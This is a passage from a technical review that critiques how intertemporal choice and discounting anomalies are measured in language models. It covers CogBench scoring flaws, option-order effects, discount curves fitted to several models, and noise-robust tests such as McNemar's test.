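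The word "now" in the speedup question's first option is a more serious mistake. Taken literally, Option 1 offers $600 today for nothing, while Option 2 offers the same $600 today at a cost of $100. Everyone should then prefer Option 1, however impatient they are, yet the benchmark would record it as a choice to wait. If an impatient model took the $500 in the delay question and then read the speedup question literally, its answers would match the human asymmetry, even though it had chosen what looked like the best immediate offer both times.

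The $99 should be $100, as it was for Americans with the same carried value. The difference hardly matters for a respondent with a discount function, because the threshold is 500/599, or 0.835, in the delay question and 500/600, or 0.833, in the speedup question. Only someone whose D(12 months) falls between the two would answer the questions differently. The difference matters more for a model that calculates returns and compares them with a round number. A model that waits only for a return of 20 per cent or more will also show the human asymmetry, because it will refuse the $99, which is 19.8 per cent of $500, but will wait in the speedup question, where the return is exactly 20 per cent.

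### What the score measures

In the human study, respondents earn points by choosing to receive gains early and make payments late. They can earn up to 5 points on each ladder and 1 on each later question. Coda-Forno and colleagues describe the four single points as "1 for each of the 4 biases", but a respondent earns each of these points by choosing the sooner option, whether or not that choice conflicts with another answer.

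The score therefore measures impatience, and two respondents who show no anomaly can score very differently. Ruth, the impatient but consistent respondent, takes every early gain and postpones every payment, so she scores 19. An exponential discounter with δ = 0.995 waits for every gain and pays every bill immediately, so it scores 0.

A consistent respondent can also score close to the human mean of 10.3. An exponential discounter with δ = 0.84 scores 3 on each ladder and waits in three of the four later questions. In the other, they take $500 now over $700 in 24 months, because the $700 is worth $494 to them today. Their total is 10. Another respondent could give the same answers on the ladders, wait for the $700, and take the $500 in the delay question but wait in the speedup question. That respondent also scores 10, but shows the delay-speedup asymmetry.

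The scoring of payments is also inconsistent. Coda-Forno and colleagues write that they use the human study's scoring system, but they describe 19 as the score of someone who always chooses the sooner amount. That person would pay every bill immediately, which earns no points in the human study. The table gives totals under both descriptions, assuming that the ladders run in the correct direction and that the later questions have the printed amounts.

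| Respondent | Late payments earn points (human study) | Early payments earn points (*CogBench* description) |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth, δ = 0.5 | 19 | 14 |
| Exponential discounter, δ = 0.84 | 10 | 9 |
| Exponential discounter, δ = 0.995 | 0 | 5 |
| Always answers "Option 1" | 13 | 18 |
| Always answers "Option 2" | 6 | 1 |

Under the second description, no exponential discounter could score 19. That score would require someone who prefers receiving $500 now to receiving $750 in a year, but also prefers paying $500 now to paying $505 in a year. The description may just be loosely worded, but if the program follows it, a model's score is not comparable with the human mean.

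### A model that always answers "Option 1"

A model that ignored the amounts and dates and always answered "1" would take every early gain and pay every bill immediately on the ladders. It would choose the sooner option in the present-bias, subadditivity and delay questions, where that option comes first, but would wait in the speedup question, where waiting comes first.

The model responds only to the option numbers, yet its answers show the two most common anomalies in people. They show the same delay-speedup asymmetry as people's answers, whether researchers compare the speedup question with the delay question or with the first ladder. They also show gain-loss asymmetry, because the model chooses "now" for both gains and payments. Its total is 13 with the human scoring, or 18 if early payments earn points, so it looks short-sighted either way.

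A model that always answers "2" does the opposite. It waits for every gain and postpones every payment, then pays $100 to bring the $600 forward. This reverses the delay-speedup asymmetry, and the model scores 6 or 1, which looks far-sighted.

Models sometimes behave this rigidly. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 psychological tasks to 54 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In one task, the models decided whether strings of letters followed a hidden grammar and placed a low or high wager on each answer. Of the 54 models, 37 always placed the same wager, even some that classified the strings accurately. None of the 13 tasks concerns discounting, so the study does not show how common such rigidity is in answers to discounting questions.

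Coda-Forno and colleagues knew that models can favour particular labels. They drew the letters for the machines at random in one of the benchmark's slot-machine tasks, and shuffled the letters between the three kinds of balloon in another task. They describe no such precaution for the discounting questions, where the printed prompts always put the same option first. They also don't mention randomising the order of the delay and speedup questions, which the human study randomised. By contrast, Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave 30 models 960 prompts each and varied the order of the options and the format of their labels.

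### GPT-4 and its contemporaries

The preprint presents results on a scale where 0 is the score of a random agent and 1 is the average human score. This scale works well when people do much better than chance, as they do in many games, but badly for discounting, where the human mean is close to chance. Someone who tosses a coin for every answer averages 2.5 points on each ladder and half a point on each later question, for a total of 9.5, and the human mean is only 0.8 points higher.

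On this scale, a difference of one point out of 19 can separate a "human" score from a "random" one, and changing a single answer in the four later questions is enough to make that difference.

Coda-Forno and colleagues found that the models' scores varied widely:

- Google's text-bison and Meta's LLaMA-2-70 were short-sighted;
- OpenAI's text-davinci-003, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's LLaMA-2-70-chat were far-sighted;
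- GPT-4 was close to the human mean.

These models date from 2022 and 2023, so the results are mainly of historical interest. GPT-4's result is also weaker than it sounds, because it could mean that GPT-4 discounted like an average person, that it was as consistent as the exponential discounter with δ = 0.84, or that its answers had little to do with the amounts. The text reports no anomaly rates for any model. Each model took the test once, so its answers could show only whether an anomaly appeared that time.

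LLaMA-2-70-chat is LLaMA-2-70 with additional training for conversation. The two models performed similarly across the benchmark, but the chat version was much more patient. Conversational training may have taught it to answer like a careful adviser. But the same contrast would appear if the original model favoured "1" and the chat version favoured "2".

The balloon task gives some reason to take this second explanation seriously. At each step, a model gives one number to inflate the balloon or another to skip. It earns points for each inflation but loses them if the balloon bursts. The models featured in the main text tended to take either no risks or every risk, and the two LLaMA models went to opposite extremes. A fixed preference for one number would produce such results, but so would a failure to understand the risk.

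In CogBench, models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgments of a model's answers, were on average 11.7 per cent closer to people across the ten behavioural measures. For discounting, however, "closer" means only that a model's total is nearer the human mean. Hou and colleagues classify the benchmark's human data as averages used only for scaling, and note that the benchmark does not compare models' errors with people's under each condition.

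### A later run with Qwen3

Javadov, Aitkazinov and colleagues (2026), in *NeuReasoner*, ran the benchmark on three sizes of Qwen3, a family of models from 2025. They compared direct answers with answers from Qwen3's built-in reasoning mode and from NeuReasoner, a procedure in which the model examines a question in several prompted roles before answering. They ran the discounting task five times at a temperature of zero, so the repetitions don't show how much the answers would change with different wording.

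Javadov and colleagues average the normalised scores from all seven tasks and call the result performance. Six of the tasks have a goal, such as winning money or estimating a probability correctly, but the discounting task has none, and a higher score on it just means more impatience. Coda-Forno and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by treating discounting as a measure of behaviour and counting only six measures as performance.

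The effect on the average is large. Multiplying each seven-task average by seven and subtracting the other six scores leaves the discounting score.

| Model | Direct answers | With NeuReasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −3.4 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | −4.3 | 2.4 |

The calculation seems sound, because combining the scores for direct answers with the other six reproduces the published standard errors. If the scores run in the direction that *CogBench* describes, both models were far more patient than people when they answered directly, and more impatient than people with NeuReasoner. That change accounts for about 43 per cent of the 8B model's gain in average performance and 53 per cent of the 32B model's, but it does not necessarily mean that either model became better at making decisions about time.

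The direct answers were patient, which agrees with Rios-Sialer and colleagues, who found Qwen3 models extremely patient but unstable on a different discounting questionnaire. The cause of the shift under NeuReasoner is less clear. Total scores must be whole numbers, and the values in the table are consistent with this if one point is worth about 0.84 on the normalised scale. The human mean would then be about 1.2 points above the random agent's. If the benchmark uses the published human mean of 10.3, Qwen3-8B went from 5 points to 12. If it uses the uncorrected mean of 11.3 from the human study's preprint, Qwen3-8B went from 6 to 13. Under the human scoring, a model that always answers "Option 2" gets 6 points and one that always answers "Option 1" gets 13.

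## Discount curves fitted to models' answers

A total like the one in *CogBench* counts how often a model picks the sooner option, not how fast it discounts. To measure the rate, researchers collect many choices at different amounts and delays, or ask the model to name an amount, and fit a discount curve to the answers. They can compare the result with an interest rate or with people's discounting. The published estimates vary widely. Some models would wait a year for an extra 4 per cent, while others act as if money due next month were almost worthless.

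### From many answers to one curve

*Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) uses a typical grid of questions. In each prompt, a user who can take one sum now or another later asks the model which to choose. The study combines 8 ratios between the two sums, 12 delays and 8 scale factors, for 768 prompts per condition. The scale factor multiplies both sums to show whether large sums change the advice when the return stays the same.

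The next step is to choose a formula and find the parameters that best reproduce the answers. Suppose a respondent finds $100 now as good as $116 in 100 days. The hyperbolic formula fits this answer with k = 0.0016 a day (0.16/100), and the exponential formula fits it equally well with a daily rate of 0.148 per cent. Their predictions differ for longer waits. To wait a year, the respondent would want $158 under the hyperbolic formula and $172 under the exponential one. Finding out which formula fits better therefore requires answers at several delays.

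A curve is fitted to all the answers, so one careless choice affects the result less than in a paired test. But fitting software will return a number even when the answers follow no curve. Nearly all the money questions in these studies offer one payment today, so a discount rate that falls as the delay grows could reflect either present bias or the interval-length effect.

### A questionnaire with 27 choices

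Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave several models a 27-item questionnaire that Kris Kirby and colleagues had used in 1999 to compare heroin patients with a control group. Each item offers a smaller sum today or a larger one after a delay of one week to about six months. The table gives each estimate of k as the value today of $100 due in 100 days.

| Respondent | k per day | Value today of $100 in 100 days |
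|---|---|---|
| Heroin patients | 0.025 | $29 |
| People in the control group | 0.013 | $43 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | $80 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | $86 |
| Claude and Gemini | 0.0016 | $86 |

By this measure, the control group discounts about eight times as steeply as Claude and Gemini.

Three different models have exactly the same k, 0.0016, which is suspicious. The questionnaire's items break even at only nine levels of k, and 0.0016 is the geometric mean of two neighbouring levels, 0.0010 and 0.0025. The estimate therefore shows little more than that these models mostly refused offers like $25 in 136 days instead of $22 today, and mostly accepted offers like $30 in 80 days instead of $25 today.

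A model could produce this pattern even if the delay had no effect on its answers. The questionnaire pairs large premiums with short waits and small premiums with long ones. A model that chose the later sum whenever it was at least 20 per cent larger would do so on every item with a break-even k of 0.0025 or more, and on no others. Its fitted k would be 0.0016, with perfect consistency. The answers of Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B matched their fitted k in 25 of 27 cases (93 per cent), which is high but does not exclude such a rule.

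Rios-Sialer and colleagues also ran a finer test on the two Qwen3 models. They kept each item's immediate sum and delay fixed and varied the later sum, up to a limit of 20 times the immediate sum, to find where the model switched from one choice to the other. If a single k described the model, its switch points would imply about the same k on every item.

| Model and format | Items with a switching point | Median k | Highest k |
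|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, direct answer | 26 of 27 | 0.018 | 0.657 |
| Qwen3-4B, written reasoning | 10 of 27 | 0.037 | 0.110 |
| Qwen3-8B, direct answer | 8 of 27 | 0.057 | 0.222 |
| Qwen3-8B, written reasoning | 12 of 27 | 0.046 | 0.269 |

These medians are all higher than the human figure of 0.013, so the models that looked extremely patient on the standard questionnaire now look impatient. The medians exclude every item without a switching point. On some of those items, the model refused to wait for any amount offered. Qwen3-4B, for example, reasoned about the choice and took $31 today over $620 in a week, which implies a k of at least 2.7 a day.

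The 20 per cent rule would explain part of this reversal. A fixed 20 per cent premium gives a k of 0.029 for a 7-day wait and 0.0011 for a 186-day wait, so a model that ignored the delay would seem to have a different k on each item. The rule would not explain Qwen3-4B's highest k, 0.657, which would mean demanding several times the immediate sum.

Sometimes the written reasoning did not support the answer. When told to answer as a heroin patient, Qwen3-4B took $47 today over $924 in 160 days but chose to wait when the later amount was $925. Its reasoning was nearly the same both times and favoured taking the money today. The same instruction made Qwen3-8B more patient when it reasoned in writing. It chose to wait on 22 of the 27 original items, sometimes explaining that delay would help with recovery, whereas real heroin patients discount more steeply than other people.

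Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that these models lack a stable preference function. The evidence supports this for the two small Qwen3 models. Claude and Gemini were given only the standard questionnaire, so their k of 0.0016 has not been checked with the test that undermined Qwen3's k.

### Choices that fit no curve

Before fitting a discount curve, a researcher can check whether a model's choices are consistent enough for one to describe them. The model should wait more often when the later sum is larger and less often when the delay is longer. One reason to check is that *Sparks of Rationality* reports that reasoning models have only "a limited representation of monetary depreciation", meaning that they only weakly represent how money loses value over time.

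Suppose a model chooses between $40 today and $55 later, and waits in 30 per cent of runs when the delay is one month, 60 per cent when it is six months and 40 per cent when it is a year. Taken at face value, these rates mean that $55 is more attractive to the model in six months than in one. No discount function that falls with time can produce this pattern, but a program will still fit one to the three rates and report a reasonable-looking discount rate, k.

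In the same study, models handled gambles with known odds better than delayed payments. With reasoning mode on, Qwen3-4B chose between gambles and sure payments almost exactly as their expected values required. Models that reasoned before answering also broke the basic rules of rational choice less often than models that did not. Gambles are probably easier because a model can calculate their expected value from the prompt alone, whereas to value a delayed payment it has to supply a discount rate, which may differ each time.

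### Exponential curves with a magnitude effect

Other researchers found more orderly choices. *Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations* reports that models discount exponentially, whereas people's answers usually fit a hyperbolic curve better. Yet the models showed a magnitude effect, a sign effect (also called gain-loss asymmetry) and the hidden-zero effect. In the hidden-zero effect, people are more willing to wait when the question spells out the zeros, as in "$100 now and $0 in a year".

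These results are compatible because an exponential curve describes how value falls with time at one size of payment. Suppose a model discounts sums around $100 with δ = 0.90 a year and sums around $10,000 with δ = 0.95. It chooses $100 now over $108 in a year, because the later payment is worth $97.20 to it today. But it chooses $10,800 in a year over $10,000 now, because the later payment is worth $10,260 to it today. At either size, delaying both payments equally would never change its choice, so it would pass every test of stationarity even though its discounting is inconsistent across sizes.

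If a model's answers about waits that start today fit an exponential curve, the measured discount rate stays constant as the wait grows. The model then probably shows neither present bias nor subadditive discounting, unless an opposite tendency cancels them out.

The researchers also tested for the decimal effect, in which people are more patient when amounts have odd cents, such as $25.12, than when they are round. The models did not show it. The researchers take this, along with the exponential curves, as a sign that models do not just repeat published findings. The curves are better evidence because hyperbolic discounting appears many times in the training data of any model trained on economics or psychology. Few texts mention the decimal effect, so a model might never have learned it.

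### Interest rates when choosing for a user

The most careful measurements of this kind come from *EconEvals*, which tested 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025. The researchers told each model that it was choosing for a user between $100 now and a larger sum later, and asked for its reasoning. They raised the later sum in small steps, from $101 to $120 for the one-year wait. They asked each question 20 times at a temperature of 1, reversing the order of the options half the time.

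A chooser with a fixed interest rate would take the $100 if the later payment were below some amount and wait if it were above. For a one-year wait at 5 per cent a year, compounded continuously, that switching point is $105.13. The researchers compared each model's choices with the switching points for many possible rates and kept the rate that fitted best. They also computed a reliability score, which is 1 if all the choices match that rate and falls as fewer of them do.

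| Model | All delays | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 12.2% | 11.1% | 9.9% | 12.6% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.8% | 6.6% | 6.9% | 5.7% | 9.0% | 0.91 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 0.87 |
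| o4-mini | 3.9% | 3.1% | 4.1% | 3.7% | 4.7% | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 0.98 |

Most of the 16 models had discount rates between 4 and 8 per cent. These are ordinary interest rates, and a careful adviser who followed Ramsey's argument would use similar ones. Newer models tended to be more reliable.

Two further experiments support the measurements. When the prompt specified an interest rate, every model tested chose in line with it at least 94 per cent of the time, so the models could do the arithmetic. The researchers also tested six models with 36 different names for the user. The choice of model explained 97.9 per cent of the variation in the estimated rates, and the name had no significant effect.

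The rates for separate delays give a rough test of the curve's shape. In 14 of the 16 models, the rate was higher for one month than for one year, as hyperbolic discounting predicts. But in 12 of the 16, it was higher for five years than for one, which hyperbolic discounting rules out. All six Claude models followed this U-shaped pattern. They may compare a one-year wait with a savings account and a five-year wait with the stock market, where people expect higher returns.

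The high one-month rates also involve very little money. GPT-4o's rate is 12.7 per cent for one month and 6.0 per cent for five years, a difference of 56 cents on $100 over a month. A small fixed allowance for the trouble of waiting would account for that. *EconEvals* suggests a similar explanation, and it fits a run in which Gemini 3 Pro Preview chose $100 now over $105 in a month, partly on the grounds that $5 was too little to justify keeping track of a future payment. A fixed allowance would also produce a magnitude effect, since 56 cents would barely change the rate on $10,000.

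### Beta and delta from two amounts

Erdem and Ashok (2025), in *Artificial Finance*, asked seven models, including GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek R1, to name amounts instead of choosing between them. The questions came from a survey that people in 53 countries had taken. In one, the models gave the sum in a year that would be as attractive as $100 now, and in another, the equivalent sum in ten years. Each model answered 100 times at a temperature of 0.7, and the researchers took the median.

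Call the one-year sum X and the ten-year sum Y. For a quasi-hyperbolic discounter,

100 = β × δ × X and 100 = β × δ^10 × Y.

Dividing one equation by the other removes β, which gives

δ = (X/Y)^(1/9) and β = 100/(δ × X).

Erdem and Ashok report that δ was above 1 for four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek. That would mean these models valued money more the later it came, which the researchers interpret as a lack of coherent reasoning. But according to their own table of medians, δ is below 1 for all seven models. The largest one-year median is $110 and the smallest ten-year median is $150. A model with both medians would have a δ of (110/150)^(1/9), or 0.966, and every other combination gives a lower value. Accidentally inverting the ratio would not explain the error, because δ would then be above 1 for all seven.

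The estimates of β also need correcting. Erdem and Ashok report that only Gemini had a β above 1, at 1.13, which is future bias, but the table's summary figures imply that at least three models did. The seven models' median one-year answers ranged from $100 to $110, with a middle value of $105 and an average of $103.60, so they must have been about $100 for three models, $105 for three and $110 for one. For a model that answers $100, β equals (Y/100)^(1/9), which was at least 1.05 because Y was at least $150. Gemini's 1.13 is what the formula gives for answers of $100 and about $300.

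The models may appear biased towards the future only because they answered the one-year and ten-year questions in different ways. They were told that no calculation was needed, and a model might well reply that $100 in a year is about as good as $100 now. The ten-year answers look more like calculations. The middle one was $259, which is $100 compounded at 10 per cent for ten years, and the lowest was $150, which is $100 plus ten years of simple interest at 5 per cent. A model that ignores interest over one year but compounds it over ten will have a β above 1 without favouring the future.

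Small changes in the one-year answer have a large effect on β. If Y is $259, a one-year answer of $105 gives a β of 1.05 and an answer of $100 gives a β of 1.11, a difference of more than 0.01 per dollar.

Interval length distorts β in the other direction. The earlier respondent with no present bias discounts by the length of the wait alone, valuing a payment L years away at e^(−0.2 × √L) of its full amount. Their answers to the two questions are $122 for one year and $188 for ten. The formulas then give a δ of 0.953 and a β of 0.86, which looks like clear present bias. The method attributes any extra discounting in the first year to a penalty on everything that is not immediate, but a lower rate for long intervals has the same effect.

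The human figures have this problem too. Across all the countries and models, the median answers were $200 for one year and $1,000 for ten, which give a β of 0.60. Some of the gap between that and 1 is probably due to the second wait being ten times as long as the first.

Another question in the survey offered $3,400 this month or $3,800 next month. At least two of the seven models mostly took the $3,400, turning down a return of almost 12 per cent for one month. Yet when the models named their own amount for waiting a whole year, none of the seven set a return above 10 per cent. Whether a model chooses between amounts or names one seems to affect its answers more than any discount rate does.

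### Patience inferred from actions

A model's discounting might also show in its choices over several steps. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, put open-weight models in the position of an unemployed worker. Each day the worker gets one job offer, with a wage drawn from a known range. A worker who accepts earns that wage every day from then on, while one who refuses collects a benefit that day and gets another offer the next. Each day there is also a small chance that the scenario ends.

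A patient worker holds out for a good wage. Suppose the benefit is $50 a day and every offer is either $100 or $200, with equal chances. Refusing $100 costs the worker $50 today but gives an even chance of earning $100 more every day from tomorrow. If d is the share of its value that income keeps when it comes a day later, including the chance that everything ends, the extra earnings are worth

0.5 × 100 × d/(1 − d).

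This equals $50 when d is 0.5. A worker with a higher d should refuse the $100, and one with a lower d should accept it. The researchers can calculate a model's d from the lowest wage it accepts.

The average estimates of the discount factor fell between 0.2 and 0.8 per round. As preferences about money, these would be absurd. With a daily discount factor of 0.8, $100 due in 30 days is worth 12 cents today, whereas a discount rate of 5 per cent a year gives a daily factor of 0.9999.

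The prompt is a strong reason not to read the estimates this way. It includes the instruction "Your objective is to maximize your lifetime income", and a model that followed this perfectly would discount later money only for the chance that everything ends. A model that accepts the $100 in the example may have failed to work out what it gives up, and the method counts this error as impatience.

Many of the choices are not consistent with any discount factor. Phi 4 Reasoning had a clear lowest acceptable wage in 758 experiments, but the researchers could calculate a discount factor in only 324 of them. Often the lowest acceptable wage was below the benefit, and giving up a benefit of $50 a day for a wage of $40 makes no sense at any level of impatience. Mistral v0.3, the smallest model, accepted almost any offer and gave no usable estimates. Gemma 3, the largest model in the main comparison,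 was the most orderly. Both reasoning versions of Phi 4 did worse than the ordinary version.

The estimated discount factors also depended on the story around the numbers. Cook and colleagues rewrote the problem as the sale of a financial asset that pays a dividend until its owner accepts an offer. Mistral Small 3.1's discount factor was 0.46 higher in the job-search version than in the asset version, while Phi 4's was 0.38 lower. The researchers had noticed that many models recognised the job-search problem from the economics literature, so memorised solutions may explain some of the difference. Even with the same model and wording, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3.

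In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) try to separate impatience from poor planning. The three newer models they tested, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, played games such as contributing to a common fund or drawing on a shared resource. Each game lasted one to five rounds and was played with a scripted partner. The paper defines the value of an action as the immediate change in the player's utility plus δ times the value of the rounds that follow. A player with δ = 1 cares only about the final outcome, and a player with δ = 0 cares only about the current round.

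A player who cares about later rounds but forgets to consider them acts just like a player with δ = 0. The researchers therefore estimate δ together with the probability that the model looks only one round ahead. They add parameters for how reliably it picks the better action, how often it repeats its last action and how often it chooses at random. They start by assuming that δ is probably close to 1, so the estimate attributes a choice to discounting only if the data support it.

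This model predicted new choices better than one that assumed perfect planning and almost no randomness. The second model removed all the imperfections at once, so the comparison does not show how much discounting contributed. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee a unique separation between preferences and faulty decisions. Short-sighted choices could therefore come from a low δ, limited planning or both.

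On standard questionnaires about sharing and the environment, the three models gave their partner's payoff almost as much weight as their own, but in the paper's games they gave weight almost entirely to their own. The questionnaires did not cover time preference, but a k or an interest rate estimated from isolated money questions could similarly fail to predict a model's choices in a game.

### Why models look both more and less patient than people

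The first studies found models less patient than people. In 2023, Ali Goli and Amandeep Singh reported this for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 tended to take the earlier reward however much larger the later one was, so its answers did not reveal a discount rate. GPT-4 would wait for a large enough reward, but its discount rates were higher than people's. Both models were more patient in languages such as German and Mandarin, which often use the present tense for future events. In 2024, Jillian Ross, Yoon Kim and Andrew Lo compared a wider range of models with people and found that most models behaved inconsistently across economic tasks.

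Much of the disagreement among recent studies comes from the human results they use for comparison. The greater capability of later models does not explain it. The table converts several estimates into the amount received in a year that would be worth the same as $100 now.

| Study | Respondent | Sum in a year as good as $100 now |
|---|---|---|
| Rios-Sialer and colleagues | People in the control group | $575 |
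| Rios-Sialer and colleagues | Claude and Gemini | $158 |
| Rios-Sialer and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, finer test | $757 |
| Erdem and Ashok | Countries and models together | $200 |
| Erdem and Ashok | Models | $105 |
| *EconEvals* | GPT-5 | $105 |
| *EconEvals* | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | $113 |

The figures for Rios-Sialer and colleagues are approximate because they extend a hyperbolic curve beyond the six months or so that their questionnaire covers. Even so, the estimates for people vary widely. In the 61-country questionnaire by Ruggeri and colleagues, the average participant wanted between $110 and $150. Someone who wants $158 is far more patient than the control group but less patient than that average participant. Whether Claude and Gemini are "more patient than humans" therefore depends on which people they are compared with.

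A study's questions also limit what it can find. The one-year offers in *EconEvals* stop at $120, which suits models that reason about interest rates, but many people in the 61-country study would have refused all of them. Kirby's questionnaire includes offers that more than double the money within weeks, and its results describe how respondents treat small sums over short waits. When *EconEvals* used a one-month wait, its rates rose too, although the difference amounted to only cents.

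The role the prompt assigns probably also has a large effect. A model choosing for a user can use market interest rates as a guide, and GPT-5's 4.9 per cent is consistent with good financial advice. A model answering as a patient in treatment has to imagine someone else's reasons for waiting or not. A model playing an unemployed worker has to solve a planning problem, and its errors will look like impatience if they lead it to settle too early. Cook and colleagues suspected from the start that models would act impatiently, because developers train assistants to give users a satisfactory result quickly, without many follow-up questions.

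A fair comparison would give the same model and the same group of people identical sums, delays and instructions, then test both on a task with several steps. None of these studies did that, so it remains possible that a model would advise a user to wait a year for 5 per cent more and then, acting for the same user, accept the first offer it receives.

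## Telling an anomaly from noise, order and wording

Someone who tosses a coin for every answer will show present bias 25 per cent of the time and the subadditive pattern (sooner, sooner, later) 12.5 per cent of the time. The delay-speedup asymmetry, like present bias, requires one "sooner" and one "later" answer, so it will also appear 25 per cent of the time.

Most respondents lean towards either the sooner or the later option. If the chance of choosing the sooner option is p for every question, each two-answer pattern has probability p(1 − p), and the subadditive pattern has probability p²(1 − p).

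| Chance of choosing sooner (p) | Present bias, or delay-speedup asymmetry | The reverse pattern | Subadditive | Superadditive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 21% | 6.3% | 14.7% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 0.7 | 21% | 21% | 14.7% | 6.3% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 9% | 8.1% | 0.9% |

Ruggeri and colleagues report a human subadditivity rate of 10.7 per cent, which chance alone would also produce at a p of about 0.44 or 0.85. People in the survey were probably not guessing, but we can't tell that from the rate alone.

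A consistent respondent who sometimes makes mistakes is more realistic than one who guesses. If each answer is wrong with probability e, a consistent person shows present bias with probability e(1 − e), whichever option they really prefer. To explain the human present-bias rate of 15 per cent this way, e would have to be about 18 per cent. *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies* (2024) makes a similar calculation for choices between gambles. The median error rates required for three types of anomaly were 4.5, 8.1 and 13.7 per cent, and the rates for some individual anomalies were nearly 20 per cent.

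### Comparing the two directions

Noise produces reversals in both directions, while present bias produces more of one kind than the other. Let p₁ be the chance of choosing the sooner option when it is immediate, and p₂ the chance when both dates are a year later. If the two answers are independent, the gap between the present-bias rate and the future-bias rate is

p₁(1 − p₂) − (1 − p₁)p₂ = p₁ − p₂.

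The gap is zero for any respondent whose leaning stays the same across both questions, even if the answers are noisy. McNemar's test uses this fact by comparing the number of respondents who showed present bias, b, with the number who showed future bias, c, leaving out those who answered both questions the same way. If the two biases are equally likely, b should be about half of b + c, and the statistic (b − c)²/(b + c) will exceed 3.84 only about 5 per cent of the time. When b + c is small, an exact binomial calculation is safer.

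The table applies the test to four imaginary groups of 200 people.

| Group | Sooner both times | Later both times | Present bias | Future bias | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| B | 70 | 70 | 50 | 10 | 26.7 |
| C | 118 | 64 | 12 | 6 | 2.0 |
| D | 60 | 70 | 25 | 45 | 5.7 |

Groups A and B have the same present-bias rate, 25 per cent, but only B provides evidence of present bias, because group A could be choosing at random. In group D, one person in eight shows present bias, but the group as a whole is biased towards the future.

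The correction can be large in real data. *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies* cites an experiment on the common ratio effect, in which people prefer a sure prize to a gamble but switch when both chances of winning shrink by the same factor. The effect appeared in 15.6 per cent of respondents' choices and its reverse in 12.9 per cent, a gap of only 2.7 percentage points. The article by Ruggeri and colleagues gives no rate for future bias, so correcting its present-bias rate this way would require going back to the data.

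Malberg and colleagues tested 20 models and a baseline that chose its answers at random. The baseline's positive and negative scores cancelled out, but its average absolute score was 0.54, compared with 0.36 for the models. A ranking by the size of reversals alone would have listed the random baseline as the most biased.

### Noise that favours one direction

McNemar's test assumes that a consistent respondent is equally likely to choose the sooner payment in both questions, but moving both payments into the future can weaken the respondent's preference. For an exponential discounter with δ = 0.8, $500 now is worth $20 more than $600 in a year. Postponing both payments by a year shrinks the difference in today's value to $16. On the choice curve that Ballard and colleagues use for people, a respondent who takes the sooner option 81 per cent of the time in the immediate question will take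 it only 76 per cent of the time in the postponed one.

In 1,000 pairs of independent answers, this discounter would appear to show present bias about 194 times and future bias about 144 times. The test statistic would be 7.4, which looks like clear evidence of present bias even though the discounter has none. A patient exponential discounter would appear to have future bias for the same reason.

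Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) prove in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* that comparing choice rates has this flaw for gambles when noise is added to the value of each option. The flaw disappears when the noise is in the preference itself, as it would be for someone whose δ varied from day to day. A language model's sampling temperature acts on the scores of the answers, which is closer to adding noise to the value of each option.

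Echenique and Tserenjigmid recommend what they call a strong test. A respondent prefers an option if they choose it more than half the time, and there is an anomaly only if that preference switches. The discounter above shows no anomaly by this test, since 81 and 76 per cent are both above half. Of 143 published experiments, 41 per cent showed the common ratio effect by this test and 7 per cent showed its reverse. In a newer data set with a wider range of gambles, the effect and its reverse each appeared in 10 per cent of cases. Echenique and Tserenjigmid suggest that researchers had mostly looked where the effect was easiest to find. They say the test could also be used for present bias.

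The strong test will miss a real change that doesn't cross one half, such as a fall from 90 to 60 per cent. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) shows how much difference this kind of caution makes. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues reviewed 323 experiments that compared people's choices between gambles with the values people put on them. Even under their strictest assumptions about noise, they could statistically distinguish only 20 per cent of the experiments from stable preferences. But when they used data that linked each person's choices and valuations, and assumed a specific form for the noise, they rejected stability in about 80 per cent of 84 groups of decisions. The departures from stability had no consistent direction.

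Their analysis also explains why averages over many people are hard to interpret. The average choice probability in a group can fall on opposite sides of one half in the two tasks, even though each stable individual's must stay on the same side. A researcher studying a model can avoid this problem by asking it each question many times, so that all the answers come from one respondent, and checking whether its choice rate on each question is above or below one half.

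For repeated runs, however, the natural pair is the immediate and postponed forms of the same version of a question, with the same sums, setting and wording. If each question gets its own conversation, the 17th answer to the immediate form has no special connection to the 17th answer to the postponed form.

### Why three answers need a different comparison

Comparing subadditive with superadditive answers does not separate subadditivity from noise, because random answers can produce the two patterns at different rates. In the table of chance rates, a respondent who ignores the dates and chooses "sooner" with probability p = 0.7 looks subadditive 14.7 per cent of the time and superadditive 6.3 per cent. The ratio of the two rates is p/(1 − p), so a guesser who favours "sooner" looks subadditive more often than superadditive, and one who favours "later" does the reverse. Present bias and future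 bias have equal chance rates because each contains one "sooner" and one "later".

Counting how often a model gives the full pattern doesn't show whether it is subadditive either. If the three answers come from separate conversations, the pattern's rate is the product of the answers' individual rates whether or not the model is subadditive, so the evidence has to come from those individual rates.

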